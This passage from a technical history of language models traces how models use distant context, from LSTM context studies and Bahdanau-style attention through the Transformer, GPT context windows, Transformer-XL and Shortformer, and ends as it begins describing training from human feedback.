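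The calculation also affects how to read the figure of 200 tokens. Khandelwal and colleagues defined the effective context as the length that brings perplexity within 1 to 2 percent of its value with unlimited context. An LSTM that used much older words perfectly, but needed them for only 1 percent of its predictions, could still have a measured effective context of 200 tokens. Their shuffling and deletion tests are better evidence that the LSTM they studied did not use older words in this way.

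Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016) proved in *Prediction with a Short Memory* that a model limited to a short window of recent tokens can achieve nearly the lowest possible average loss. Their bound depends on $I$, the mutual information between the past and future of a sequence, which measures how much the past reveals about everything that follows. The best model that uses only the last $\ell$ tokens has an average loss at most $I/\ell$ above that of an ideal predictor that uses the entire past. If $I$ is 100 nats, for example, a window of 5,000 tokens keeps the difference to at most 0.02 nats, however far back the dependencies reach.

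In the proof, when a model with a short window predicts a token badly because it lacks some older fact, that token carries information about the fact and is now inside the window. Once "Marguerite" has appeared on page 40, the model can predict the name on page 41. Only $I$ nats of such information exist, so large errors of this kind must be rare. The theorem applies to the best possible model for each window length, and a counting model would need exponentially more data as $\ell$ grows to come close to it. For a long novel, $I$ could also be large enough to make the bound uninformative.

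Sharan and colleagues found the result encouraging for applications such as financial forecasting, where average error is what matters. For language, they took it as a warning that average error is a poor measure of long-range understanding, and they suggested scoring models at selected positions or giving more weight to uncommon words. Researchers later tried losses that more directly reward the use of distant context.

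### Separating the incentive from the architecture

Pascanu and colleagues' artificial task isolates the difficulty of training a recurrent network. The loss depended entirely on two distant symbols, so the network had to remember them to reduce it, yet standard training still failed beyond 20 steps. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's results at more than 1,000 steps show that a different architecture can remove much of this difficulty.

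On ordinary text, the incentive to use distant context matters more than preventing gradients from shrinking. Pascanu and colleagues also used their penalty on shrinking gradients to train networks that predicted Penn Treebank text one character at a time. The penalty lowered the test loss only from 1.42 to 1.41 bits per character. When they had the networks predict the fifth character ahead, which they expected to depend more on older context, the penalty lowered the loss from 3.89 to 3.74. The penalty helped noticeably only when the task made more use of distant context. The small effect of Chelba and colleagues' four-word segments also fits this explanation.

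Vanishing gradients cannot fully explain why Daniluk and colleagues' model favoured the last five positions, because its attention mechanism gave it a direct path to earlier ones. A weak incentive to use distant words could explain it, but so could the model's short memory, if the useful words lay more than 15 positions back. Daniluk and colleagues also tested their language models on questions about children's stories, where the task was to fill in a word missing from a sentence. When the missing word was a name, the models found it about 53 percent of the time, with or without attention. Other researchers' systems, trained specifically on such questions, reached 69 to 73 percent. This suggests that the training task made a difference, although those systems also had different architectures.

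Khandelwal and colleagues found the clearest sign that LSTMs failed to use information from distant words, even though it would have lowered their ordinary loss. They added a cache that stored the LSTM's earlier states and raised the probability of words that had followed similar states. For words whose only earlier occurrence was more than 50 tokens back, perplexity without the cache was 28 percent higher on the Penn Treebank and 53 percent higher on Wikipedia. However, the cache made predictions worse for many words that had not appeared before.

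LAMBADA cannot separate the two causes, because both affected the models that failed it. Training on ordinary novels with the ordinary loss gave them little incentive to remember distant words, and their architecture made those words hard to recover. The causes also reinforce each other. A recurrent network has to use some of its limited state to remember a name, and if this raises the loss on the other 99 percent of tokens by more than about 0.02 nats each, forgetting the name gives a lower total loss.

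In Sun and Iyyer's experiment, the Transformer recovered far more of the distant words than the network that averaged older text, although both had trained only to predict the next token. Using distant words improved predictions only slightly, but that was enough to train a network that could look them up individually.

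## How attention weights words by content, 2014 to 2017

Attention, the mechanism that lets a Transformer look up individual words, began as a fix for a problem in machine translation. Neural translators in 2014 consisted of two recurrent networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder converted the source sentence into a vector, and the decoder predicted each word of the translation from that vector and the words it had already produced. The vector had a fixed size of about a thousand numbers, so long sentences had to fit into the same space as short ones.

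In *On the Properties of Neural Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) measured how sentence length affected English-to-French translation. They used BLEU, which scores from 0 to 100 how closely the word sequences in a translation match those in a human one. Their network scored 20.99 on sentences of 10 to 20 words but 13.92 on the whole test set. Moses, an older system that translates phrase by phrase, scored 32.00 on the same shorter sentences and 33.30 on the whole set. One long sentence was about how a state could guarantee access to licensed marijuana while banning cannabis businesses near schools. The network's French version was about balancing children's rights within a blood-collection company. Cho and colleagues suggested that a network might "sacrifice" some topics in a long sentence to remember others. However, they had trained it only on sentences of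 up to 30 words, so unfamiliar lengths may explain part of the decline.

One remedy was to keep the fixed vector and shorten the input. *Overcoming the Curse of Sentence Length for Neural Machine Translation* (2014) split long sentences into clauses and translated each one separately, which improved the results.

### Alignment weights in translation

Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept a vector for every source word instead. Their encoder read the sentence in both directions, so the vector $h_j$ for word $j$ reflected the entire sentence but mainly the words around $j$. Before writing word $i$ of the translation, the decoder combined these vectors in three steps:

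$$e_{ij} = a(s_{i-1}, h_j), \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

A small network, $a$, compares the decoder's current state, $s_{i-1}$, with each source word and gives the word a score. Softmax turns the scores into weights. The weighted sum of the source words' vectors, $c_i$, helps predict the next word of the translation. The decoder's state changes after every word, so the weights change too. In the older design, $c_i$ was the same vector at every step.

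The training data did not mark which English word corresponded to which French one. Training only raised the probability of the correct translation, and the gradient passed through the attention weights to the scoring network. The network still learned sensible alignments. When it translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the largest weight was first on "Area", then on "Economic", and then on "European".

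Bahdanau and colleagues trained each design twice, with different limits on sentence length, and tested all four networks on the same 3,003 sentences.

| Longest training sentence | BLEU with a fixed vector | BLEU with attention |
|---|---|---|
| 30 words | 13.93 | 21.50 |
| 50 words | 17.82 | 26.75 |

The attention network with the 30-word limit outscored the fixed-vector network with the 50-word limit. The better attention network showed no decline on test sentences of 50 words or more, while the fixed-vector networks did much worse on them than on short sentences. One test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients "based on his status as a health care worker". The fixed-vector network translated this as "based on his state of health", while the attention network translated it correctly. With longer training, the attention network scored 28.45, still below Moses at 33.30. On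 sentences containing only words in its vocabulary, it scored slightly higher than Moses, 36.15 to 35.63.

The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of attention, because the fixed-vector encoder read in only one direction. But the attention network also trained more slowly. With the 50-word limit, it received fewer than half as many updates as the fixed-vector network in about the same time.

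Later tests disagreed about very long sentences. *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) reported no decline beyond 70 words for a deeper attention model. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017) concluded that attention had only "somewhat" remedied the difficulty with long sentences. In its English-to-Spanish tests, a phrase-based system did better on sentences of more than 60 tokens, and beyond 80 tokens the neural translations were far too short. *Attention Focusing for Neural Machine Translation by Bridging Source and Target Embeddings* (2017) attributed a similar decline to a 50-word limit in training and to decoders that stopped early. Neither problem is caused by a fixed vector, so attention could remove the fixed-vector bottleneck and still leave long sentences hard to translate.

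### Queries, keys and values

Bahdanau and colleagues still relied on recurrent networks to produce the vectors that attention combined. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrence in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their architecture, the Transformer, also uses self-attention, which applies attention within a single text so that each token's vector takes in information from other tokens. The original Transformer translated text using an encoder and a decoder. Its decoder also used attention to draw on the source sentence, much as the 2014 network did.

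Each token enters a layer as a vector, which had 512 numbers in the standard model. The layer multiplies this vector by three matrices of learned weights to produce three shorter vectors:

- The **query** determines which other tokens the current token draws on.
- The **key** determines which queries a token matches.
- The **value** is the content that a token contributes.

Daniluk and colleagues divided their LSTM's output vectors for much the same reason. To score a pair of tokens, the layer takes the dot product of one token's query and the other's key: it multiplies matching components and adds the results. It divides each score by the square root of $d_k$, the number of components in a key, applies softmax and adds up the values with the resulting weights. For all tokens at once, the formula is:

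$$\text{Attention}(Q, K, V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values, and $QK^\top$ contains the dot product of every query with every key. The 2014 design computed each score with a small neural network. Dot products are faster in practice because computers multiply matrices very efficiently.

Suppose the context is three tokens from the lighthouse novel, "Marguerite", "lamp" and "signed", and the model has to predict what follows "signed". The vectors below are made up. The keys have four components, so the layer divides each dot product by 2. The query for "signed" is (2, 0, 0, 0).

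| Token | Key | Value | Dot product | Scaled score | Exponential | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marguerite | (2, 0, 0, 0) | (10, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.79 |
| lamp | (0, 2, 0, 0) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| signed | (0, 0, 2, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |

The exponentials add up to 9.39. Each weight is an exponential divided by that total, so the weights add up to 1 before rounding. The weighted sum of the values is about (7.9, 1.1), which comes mostly from "Marguerite".

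If "lit" replaces "signed" and has the query (0, 2, 0, 0) but the same key and value, the scaled scores become 0, 2 and 0, the weights 0.11, 0.79 and 0.11, and the result (1.1, 7.9). "Marguerite" and "lamp" keep the same vectors and positions, and the matrices stay the same. Bengio and colleagues' fixed matrices for each position could not adapt in this way. A query of all zeros would give every token a weight of one third, the plain average that CBOW uses.

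Training adjusts the matrices to produce useful queries and keys. If more weight on "Marguerite" would have made the correct next token more probable, the gradient update changes the matrices to raise that word's score. The same matrices apply to every text, so the change also affects the scores of other names after other verbs.

Dividing by the square root of $d_k$ keeps the scores small enough for training to work. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of 64 numbers. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has a standard deviation of 8. Unscaled scores of 16, 0 and 0 would therefore not be unusual, and softmax would give the first token all but about two ten-millionths of the weight. A small change in the scores would barely affect the weights, leaving almost no gradient to learn from. Dividing by 8, the square root of 64, turns these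 scores into the 2, 0 and 0 of the example.

### Several heads, a mask and positions

If a prediction depends on both the keeper's name and the object she is holding, a single weighted sum can only blend the two values. The Transformer therefore runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own query, key and value matrices, and another learned matrix combines their results. The standard model had eight heads per layer. Each worked with vectors one eighth as long as the token's own, so the eight together required about as much computation as one full-sized head.

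In English-to-German translation tests, a model with one attention head scored 24.9 BLEU, models with eight or sixteen heads scored 25.8, and a model with thirty-two scored 25.4. Heads in a trained encoder behaved differently from one another. Many linked "making" to the distant words "more difficult", which complete the phrase, and two others apparently linked "its" to the noun it stood for.

During training, the decoder processes a whole text at once. Without a restriction, it could see the next token at each position and would learn to copy it instead of predicting it. A causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. In the example, "Marguerite" can draw only on itself, "lamp" on the first two tokens and "signed" on all three. The mask lets the network learn from every prediction in a text in one pass.

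Nothing in the attention formula depends on where a token stands. Swapping "Marguerite" and "lamp" would swap two rows of the table and leave the result for "signed" unchanged. On its own, a single attention layer ignores word order, as CBOW does. A mask and several layers together let some information about order through, but Vaswani and colleagues supplied it directly by adding a position encoding to each token's vector before the first layer:

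$$PE_{(pos,\,2i)} = \sin\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right), \qquad PE_{(pos,\,2i+1)} = \cos\left(\frac{pos}{10000^{2i/512}}\right)$$

Here $pos$ is the token's position and $i$ numbers the pairs of components. The first pair repeats about every 6 tokens and the last about every 60,000, so the encodings distinguish both nearby and distant positions. For any fixed distance, the same matrix converts the encoding of any position into the encoding of the position that far away. Vaswani and colleagues expected this to help the model learn patterns such as "three tokens back". They also hoped the waves would work on texts longer than those in training. Learned encodings did almost as well, scoring 25.7 BLEU against 25.8. Later developers replaced both kinds to extend the context window.

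Each layer applied attention, then used a small network to process each token's vector separately. The standard model had six of these layers in its encoder and six in its decoder. A softmax then converted the decoder's last vector at each position into probabilities for the next token.

### Shorter paths and quadratic cost

In a recurrent network, information about the name on page 1 of the lighthouse novel has to persist through nearly 16,000 state updates to affect the signature on page 40. In a Transformer with a large enough window, a single attention step connects the two positions. The gradient follows the same short path back, so it is much less likely to vanish. Distance alone does not weaken the connection, but a relevant token can still lose weight as the number of other tokens grows, which is called attention dilution.

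Recurrent networks also have to compute each state before the next. A Transformer layer can process all positions of a training text at the same time, which suits graphics processors. A Transformer still generates text one token at a time, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

Attention compares every pair of tokens, so a text of $n$ tokens requires $n^2$ dot products, and doubling its length quadruples that number. A sequence of 512 tokens requires about 262,000 dot products, and the 16,000 tokens of the novel's first forty pages require 256 million. A causal mask makes nearly half of these unnecessary, but the growth is still quadratic. These figures are for one head in one layer. *On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) multiplies them by the number of heads and layers to get the computation for a whole model.

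Self-attention needs fewer operations than recurrence for the sentence-length texts typical of translation. Vaswani and colleagues estimated that a self-attention layer needs roughly $n^2 d$ operations and a recurrent layer $n d^2$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $d$ is the length of a token's vector. With $d = 512$ and a sentence of 50 tokens, attention needs about a tenth as many operations. The two are equal at 512 tokens, and at 16,000 attention needs about 31 times as many. Bahdanau and colleagues had already warned that scoring every source word for every target word might limit their method to tasks with short texts. Restricting attention to the $r$ nearest tokens would reduce the number of operations to about $r n d$, but information from a distant token would then need up to about $n/r$ steps. Developers later tried many such compromises to make context windows longer. FlashAttention,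 a popular faster implementation, makes better use of the hardware, but *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) points out that its number of operations still grows quadratically with the length of the text.

There is good evidence that no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth on every input. *On The Computational Complexity of Self-Attention* (2022) proved quadratic lower bounds by assuming the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. Under the same assumption, Haverbeck, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficiently Approximating Attention Is Hard* that even rough approximations can't always be computed quickly. If all values lie between 0 and 1, always answering 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, and no algorithm substantially faster than $n^2$ can guarantee a smaller error on all inputs.

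OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the hypothesis a month later, in October 2026. Their algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. Huang and Chen (2026) explain in *Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* that the main lower bounds for attention still hold, because the proofs need only the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, given two lists of $n$ vectors of zeros and ones, finding a pair with no 1 in the same place takes close to $n^2$ time, even for fairly short vectors. Chukhin (2026) confirms in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* that the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis is still open. Haverbeck and colleagues built on one of the proofs that are still valid, so their result probably holds as well.

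These bounds apply to the hardest inputs, and to queries and keys whose number of components grows at least slowly with the length of the text. Huang and Chen found faster algorithms for vectors with a fixed number of components. With two or three components, the time grows almost in proportion to $n$. With the 64 components of a standard Transformer head, their formula gives a time of about $n^{1.94}$ instead of $n^2$, which would save little in practice.

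### Translation results

Vaswani and colleagues tested a standard and a larger Transformer on translation from English into German and French. The ensembles in the table below combine the predictions of several models.

| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Training operations (German) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier single model | 26.03 | 40.56 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ |
| Best earlier ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
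| Standard Transformer | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Large Transformer | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The standard model in "Attention Is All You Need" trained for 12 hours on eight graphics processors. It beat the best earlier ensemble at translating into German with about one twenty-third of the computation, as estimated from training time and hardware speed, but trailed several earlier systems on French. The large model trained for 3.5 days and led on both languages. The paper's abstract and results table give its French score as 41.8, but the running text gives 41.0.

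These scores show that attention could replace recurrence in translation, and with less computation. They are weak evidence of how well attention uses distant context, because the models translated one sentence at a time. Sun and Iyyer's later test is better evidence of this.

### What attention left unchanged

The networks in both papers learned to predict the next token of a correct translation from the source sentence and the tokens before it. Vaswani and colleagues made one adjustment, label smoothing, which moves a tenth of the target probability from the correct token to the rest of the vocabulary. It improved the translations, raising BLEU from 25.3 to 25.8, even though the average loss got worse, with perplexity rising from 4.67 to 4.92. Smoothing applies equally to every position, so the loss still gives a name no more weight than a comma.

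Attention models could still only read a limited window of text. No query can retrieve a name outside that window, and because computation grows with the square of the window's length, developers have a strong reason to keep it short.

Inside the window, the network learns to assign attention weights by minimizing the same loss that trains the rest of it. The weights therefore reflect what helps predict the next token, which may differ from what a reader would find important. When Bahdanau and colleagues' network translated "the man" as "l'homme", it used "man" as well as "the" to choose the article, because the French article can be "le", "la", "les" or "l'" depending on the noun. Few readers would care about that choice, but getting it right lowers the loss. A sentence explaining why Marguerite came to the lighthouse could be the most important in the novel and still get almost no weight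 on page 40 if it does not help predict the next word.

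## The first GPT models and their fixed windows, 2018 to 2021

Radford and colleagues trained OpenAI's first GPT model (2018) to predict the next token. They kept only the Transformer's decoder because they had no source sentence to encode. Their network had 12 layers of masked self-attention, each with 12 heads.

Radford and colleagues chose both the architecture and the training text to help the model use distant context. Other researchers had already pretrained LSTMs similarly, but they argued that LSTMs limited those models to a short range. They expected attention to provide a "more structured memory for handling long-term dependencies". Their 7,000 books contained long stretches of continuous text. A common alternative, the One Billion Word Benchmark, was about the same size, but its sentences were shuffled, so a model could not learn from it how one paragraph relates to the next.

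The pretraining objective contributed more to the results than the architecture did. Replacing the Transformer with an LSTM lowered the average score across eight labelled tasks by 5.6 points, while skipping pretraining lowered it by 14.8, from 74.7 to 59.9. Most of these tasks involve only a sentence or two, so they are a weak test of how well a model handles long text. The LSTM also had only one layer, compared with the Transformer's twelve. The pretrained Transformer correctly answered 59.0 percent of questions about passages from school English exams, compared with 53.3 percent for the best earlier system. Those passages are longer, but the two systems differed in many ways besides architecture.

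### Larger windows and LAMBADA

OpenAI doubled the first GPT's 512-token window twice in the next two years. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) introduced GPT-2 with a window of 1,024 tokens, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) introduced GPT-3 with 2,048. Both models kept the next-token objective and most of the original architecture.

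| Model | Context window | Parameters | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (2018) | 512 tokens | 0.1 billion | not reported |
| GPT-2 (2019) | 1,024 tokens | 1.5 billion | 52.7%, or 63.2% with a filter |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 2,048 tokens | 175 billion | 76.2%, or 86.4% with examples |

In LAMBADA, the test on which standard LSTMs had scored zero, a model must predict the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read all of it. GPT-2 got more than half of the answers right. Many of its mistakes were reasonable next words that could not end the sentence, since the model had no indication that the sentence was about to end. Filtering out such words raised its accuracy to 63.2 percent.

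Brown and colleagues also made the task clearer by putting several solved passages, each with a blank and its missing word, into the context window before the passage that GPT-3 had to complete. This raised its accuracy from 76.2 to 86.4 percent, although a single example lowered it to 72.5. Some of the improvement over GPT-2 therefore came from a better explanation of the task. The method also gave developers a new reason to want a long window, because GPT-3 could pick up a task from examples without further training, and 2,048 tokens typically had room for 10 to 100 of them.

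GPT-3's training data contained a significant minority of the LAMBADA passages. This seems to have made little difference, because the model scored 86.0 percent on the passages that did not overlap with it.

The scores are good evidence that GPT models used the whole of a short passage, but not that the longer windows helped. LAMBADA passages average 75 tokens, which would easily fit in the first GPT's window. Radford and colleagues also tested four sizes of GPT-2, and accuracy rose from 46.0 percent for the smallest to 63.2 percent for the largest, even though all four had the same 1,024-token window.

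From the first GPT to GPT-3, the number of parameters grew about 1,500-fold, while the window grew fourfold. GPT-3's window could hold about five pages of the lighthouse novel. It would have needed to be nearly eight times as long for the model to use "Marguerite" from page 1 when predicting the signature on page 40.

### Why the windows stayed short

Memory was one obstacle to longer windows, because a standard program stores all the attention weights during training. For one 512-token sequence, the first GPT had about 38 million of them, including those for masked pairs. GPT-3's 96 layers of 96 heads would have had about 39 billion for one 2,048-token sequence, and 2.4 trillion for 16,000 tokens. To reduce memory use, Brown and colleagues used sparse attention in alternate layers, skipping most of the more distant pairs. In *Shortformer*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2020) put the practical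 limit of the time at a few thousand tokens.

Position encodings also limited the window. The first GPT learned a separate vector for each of its 512 positions, whereas Vaswani and colleagues had used sine and cosine waves. It therefore had no vector for a 513th token. Developers could add more vectors, but these would be meaningless until the model had trained on longer sequences.

Developers also cut the training text into segments as long as the window, usually ignoring sentence boundaries, and the model processed each segment on its own. If the segments are four words long and the text is "Marguerite climbed the stairs and lit the lamp", the second segment starts at "and", so the model has to predict "lit" from "and" alone. Dai, Yang and colleagues later named this problem context fragmentation.

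In longer segments, a smaller share of tokens has little text before them. Press and colleagues calculated that only half of the tokens in a 128-token segment have at least 64 others before them, compared with 94 percent in a segment of 1,024. But a long segment may contain unrelated text. When documents were shorter than GPT-3's window, its developers packed several into one training sequence, separated by a marker.

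A sliding window avoids fragmentation during testing and use. The window moves forward one token at a time, so every prediction after the first few has as much context as the model allows. But each move changes the position of every token in the window, so an ordinary Transformer has to process them all again. In Press and colleagues' tests with 3,072-token inputs, this reprocessing cut the speed from 14,700 tokens a second to 5.

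### Transformer-XL

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer-XL*, let a Transformer use text from before the current segment. Their model saves the vectors that each layer computes for one segment and makes them available to the next. If $h^{n-1}_{\tau}$ stands for the vectors that layer $n-1$ produced for segment $\tau$, then layer $n$ has the following input for the next segment:

$$\tilde{h}^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1} = \left[\,\mathrm{SG}(h^{\,n-1}_{\tau}) \circ h^{\,n-1}_{\tau+1}\,\right]$$

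The circle joins the two lists of vectors end to end. The layer computes queries only for the new tokens, but keys and values for both the new and the saved ones. In the four-word example, the query for "and" can now match the key for "Marguerite". SG stands for "stop gradient", which means that training treats the saved vectors as fixed numbers and does not follow the gradient back into the earlier segment.

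Information can travel further than one segment because the saved vectors contain some information from the segment before theirs. Each layer extends the reach by at most one segment. With 12 layers and 512-token segments, a prediction could in principle depend on text about 6,000 tokens back.

Stopping the gradient has the same drawback for training as in recurrent networks. But Transformer-XL passes on a vector for every saved token in every layer, rather than only the latest state as a recurrent network does, so it does not have to compress a whole segment into one vector.

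Saved vectors also conflict with ordinary position encodings. Yang and Le (2019), in an announcement also titled *Transformer-XL*, give the example of two four-token segments with positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, 1, 2, 3. The model cannot tell from these numbers which of the two tokens at position 0 came first. When Press and colleagues saved vectors in a Transformer with ordinary encodings, its perplexity was 41.59, much worse than the 18.65 of their standard model.

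Dai and colleagues replaced absolute positions with distances. In their model, the score that token $i$ gives to an earlier token $j$ is the sum of four parts:

$$\text{score}_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j + q_i \cdot r_{i-j} + u \cdot k_j + v \cdot r_{i-j}$$

- $q_i \cdot k_j$ compares the current token's query with the earlier token's key, as in ordinary attention.
- $q_i \cdot r_{i-j}$ allows the current token to favour certain distances. The vector $r_{i-j}$ represents the distance between the tokens.
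- $u \cdot k_j$ favours certain tokens whatever the query is. The vector $u$ is learned and is the same at every position.
- $v \cdot r_{i-j}$ favours certain distances whatever the query is, using another learned vector, $v$.

The distance vectors come from sine and cosine waves, so the model can compute one for any distance. On Wikipedia articles, Dai and colleagues trained with an attention length of 384 tokens and tested with 1,600. They compared the new encoding with older ones, including Vaswani and colleagues' waves, and only models with the new encoding improved when given more context than in training.

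### How much further Transformer-XL reached

On the same articles, Transformer-XL had a perplexity of 24.0, against 33.0 for a recurrent network of equal size. Dai and colleagues also reported that it learned dependencies 80 percent longer than recurrent networks did and 450 percent longer than plain Transformers did. They measured this by increasing the context step by step until the improvement over the best short-context model in the group fell below a threshold, both for all the words in the test and for only the hardest ones.

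| Model | Useful context, hardest 10% | Useful context, all words |
|---|---|---|
| *First group* | | |
| Transformer-XL, 151 million parameters | 900 words | 700 words |
| QRNN, a recurrent network | 500 words | 300 words |
| LSTM | 400 words | 200 words |
| *Second group* | | |
| Transformer-XL, 128 million parameters | 700 words | 500 words |
| Plain Transformer | 128 words | 128 words |

The 80 percent figure matches the gap between 900 and 500 words, and the 450 percent figure matches the gap between 700 and 128. The larger figure is less impressive than it sounds, because the plain Transformer's result was 128 on both hard words and all words, which suggests that 128 was simply its segment length. GPT-2, released the same year, had a window eight times as long. The LSTM's result of 200 words is consistent with what Khandelwal and colleagues had found.

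Part of the improvement in perplexity did not depend on distant words. Dai and colleagues tested Transformer-XL on the One Billion Word Benchmark, whose shuffled sentences contain no long-range dependencies. Saving vectors from the previous segment still lowered perplexity from 27.1 to 25.2, or 7 percent, because it gave the model the earlier part of sentences split between segments. On the Wikipedia articles, where distant text could help, it lowered perplexity from 29.0 to 26.8, or about 8 percent. The datasets and models were different, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the benefit came from giving the first tokens of each segment some earlier context.

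Saved vectors also made testing faster, because Transformer-XL did not process old tokens again. With an attention length of 3,800, it was 1,874 times as fast as a plain Transformer with a sliding window.

OpenAI nevertheless kept fixed windows in GPT-2 and GPT-3. It lowered perplexity by training bigger models on more text. On the Wikipedia articles used to test Transformer-XL, the best Transformer-XL model had a perplexity of 18.3. GPT-2 reached 17.5 without training on those articles, although it had six times as many parameters.

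### How much of the window the models used

Press and colleagues trained several versions of a 247-million-parameter Transformer on the same Wikipedia articles, each with a different input length. They tested each version twice, once on separate segments and once with a sliding window.

| Input length | Perplexity, separate segments | Perplexity, sliding window |
|---|---|---|
| 128 tokens | 23.81 | 19.76 |
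| 512 tokens | 20.10 | 18.41 |
| 1,024 tokens | 19.11 | 17.97 |
| 3,072 tokens | 18.65 | 17.92 |

Every increase in length helped when the text was split into separate segments. But with the sliding window, going from 1,024 to 3,072 tokens lowered perplexity by only 0.05, so most of the apparent benefit of the longest inputs had come from having fewer tokens near the start of a segment.

The training schedule was partly responsible for this limit. Press and colleagues trained another copy on 128-token inputs for the first 50 of its 205 passes through the data, then switched to 3,072 tokens. Its perplexity was 17.52 instead of 18.65 on separate segments and 16.89 instead of 17.92 with a sliding window, and training took 13 percent less time. Models that switched to inputs shorter than 3,072 tokens did worse, so long inputs apparently hurt early in training but helped later.

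The final model, Shortformer, combined this schedule with saved vectors. It added position encodings to the queries and keys but not to the values, which kept explicit position information out of the saved vectors. It processed 512 new tokens at a time along with 512 saved ones. It trained 65 percent faster than the standard model and reached a perplexity of 17.47.

O'Connor and Andreas, whose shuffling experiments showed that word order matters less than one might expect, also measured which words in distant text are useful. Their models had GPT-2's architecture, and they calculated how much of the benefit of the earlier 512-token passage each alteration removed:

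$$\text{share lost} = \frac{L_{\text{altered}} - L_{\text{full}}}{L_{\text{none}} - L_{\text{full}}}$$

Here $L$ is the average loss with the altered passage, the full passage or no passage. If the loss is 3.00 without the passage, 2.96 with the full passage and 2.97 with only its nouns, deleting the other words removes a quarter of the benefit.

| What remained of the earlier passage | Share lost, next 256 tokens | Share lost, following 256 tokens |
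|---|---|---|
| All sentences, in random order | 17% | 14% |
| Only the nouns | 20% | none |
| Only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Nothing, replaced by the 512 tokens before it | 55% | 69% |

The last row indicates that the passage gave the model more than the topic. Replacement text from earlier in the same document, which usually had a similar subject, was much less useful. Most of the benefit came from the nouns, and for the more distant predictions, keeping only the nouns worked slightly better than keeping the full passage. Deleting words cannot add information, so O'Connor and Andreas suspected that the shorter version made it harder for the model to overfit, or learn accidental details of its training text.

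They trained a new model for each alteration so that it could adapt to the altered context. Deleting words did far more damage when they altered the text only during testing, as Khandelwal and colleagues had done with LSTMs.

The percentages are also shares of a small total improvement. Extending the context from 256 to 768 tokens lowered perplexity by roughly 4 percent, or about 0.04 nats per token.

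Tokens differ widely around that average. *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* (Sun, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) examined two Transformers that accepted up to about 8,000 tokens by using forms of attention that need less computation. Text more than 2,000 tokens back improved predictions for only a small set of tokens, such as words that the models could copy from it. A name like "Marguerite" could be such a word. The distant text did not help on tasks that required predicting whole sentences. Among the books in the test data, literary novels benefited most from it.

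## Training on human feedback, 2017 to 2022

GPT-3 could use all of a short passage, but OpenAI had trained it only to predict existing text. Between 2020 and 2022, the company's researchers argued that this was the wrong objective for a model that people would ask to perform tasks.

Stiennon and colleagues criticized the next-token loss for summarization on three grounds. The loss treats invented facts and unexpected synonyms equally. It pushes a model to imitate every human-written summary in its training data, even the bad ones. It also trains the model only on text that people wrote, but in use the model has to continue its own text, including its mistakes.

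Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) argued more broadly, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". They trained GPT-3 further to produce the InstructGPT models, which OpenAI announced in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). OpenAI illustrated the problem by asking GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 replied with four more requests of the same kind, starting with one to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. GPT-3 had used its context, since the reply closely copied the form of the request. The reply would be a sensible prediction if the request came from a list of exercises on a web page.

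Both groups had evidence that next-token loss is a poor guide to quality. Stiennon and colleagues paid labelers to compare pairs of summaries by the same model. When the model had been trained on human examples, labelers preferred the summary with the higher log probability 54 percent of the time, hardly better than chance, while two labelers agreed with each other 71 percent of the time. This is partly because every extra token lowers a text's log probability. The shorter summary had the higher log probability in about three pairs out of four, but labelers slightly preferred longer ones. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on human-written replies and found that the loss on unseen replies stopped improving after one pass through the data. People still preferred models that had trained for longer, so the researchers used sixteen passes.

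### From Atari games to summaries

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to get a high score, called the reward. Something has to calculate that score, but nobody can write a formula for a good summary. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used people's judgements to train a model that calculates the score, and tested this on simulated robots and Atari games. People saw two examples of behaviour and chose the better one, the model learned to predict their choices, and the program controlling the robot or playing the game was trained to get a high score from the model.

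Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the method to language models in *Fine-tuning language models from human preferences*, training them to continue texts in a given style and to summarize. The summarizers mostly copied from the source text. The labelers liked this, but the researchers often disagreed with them about which summaries were good.

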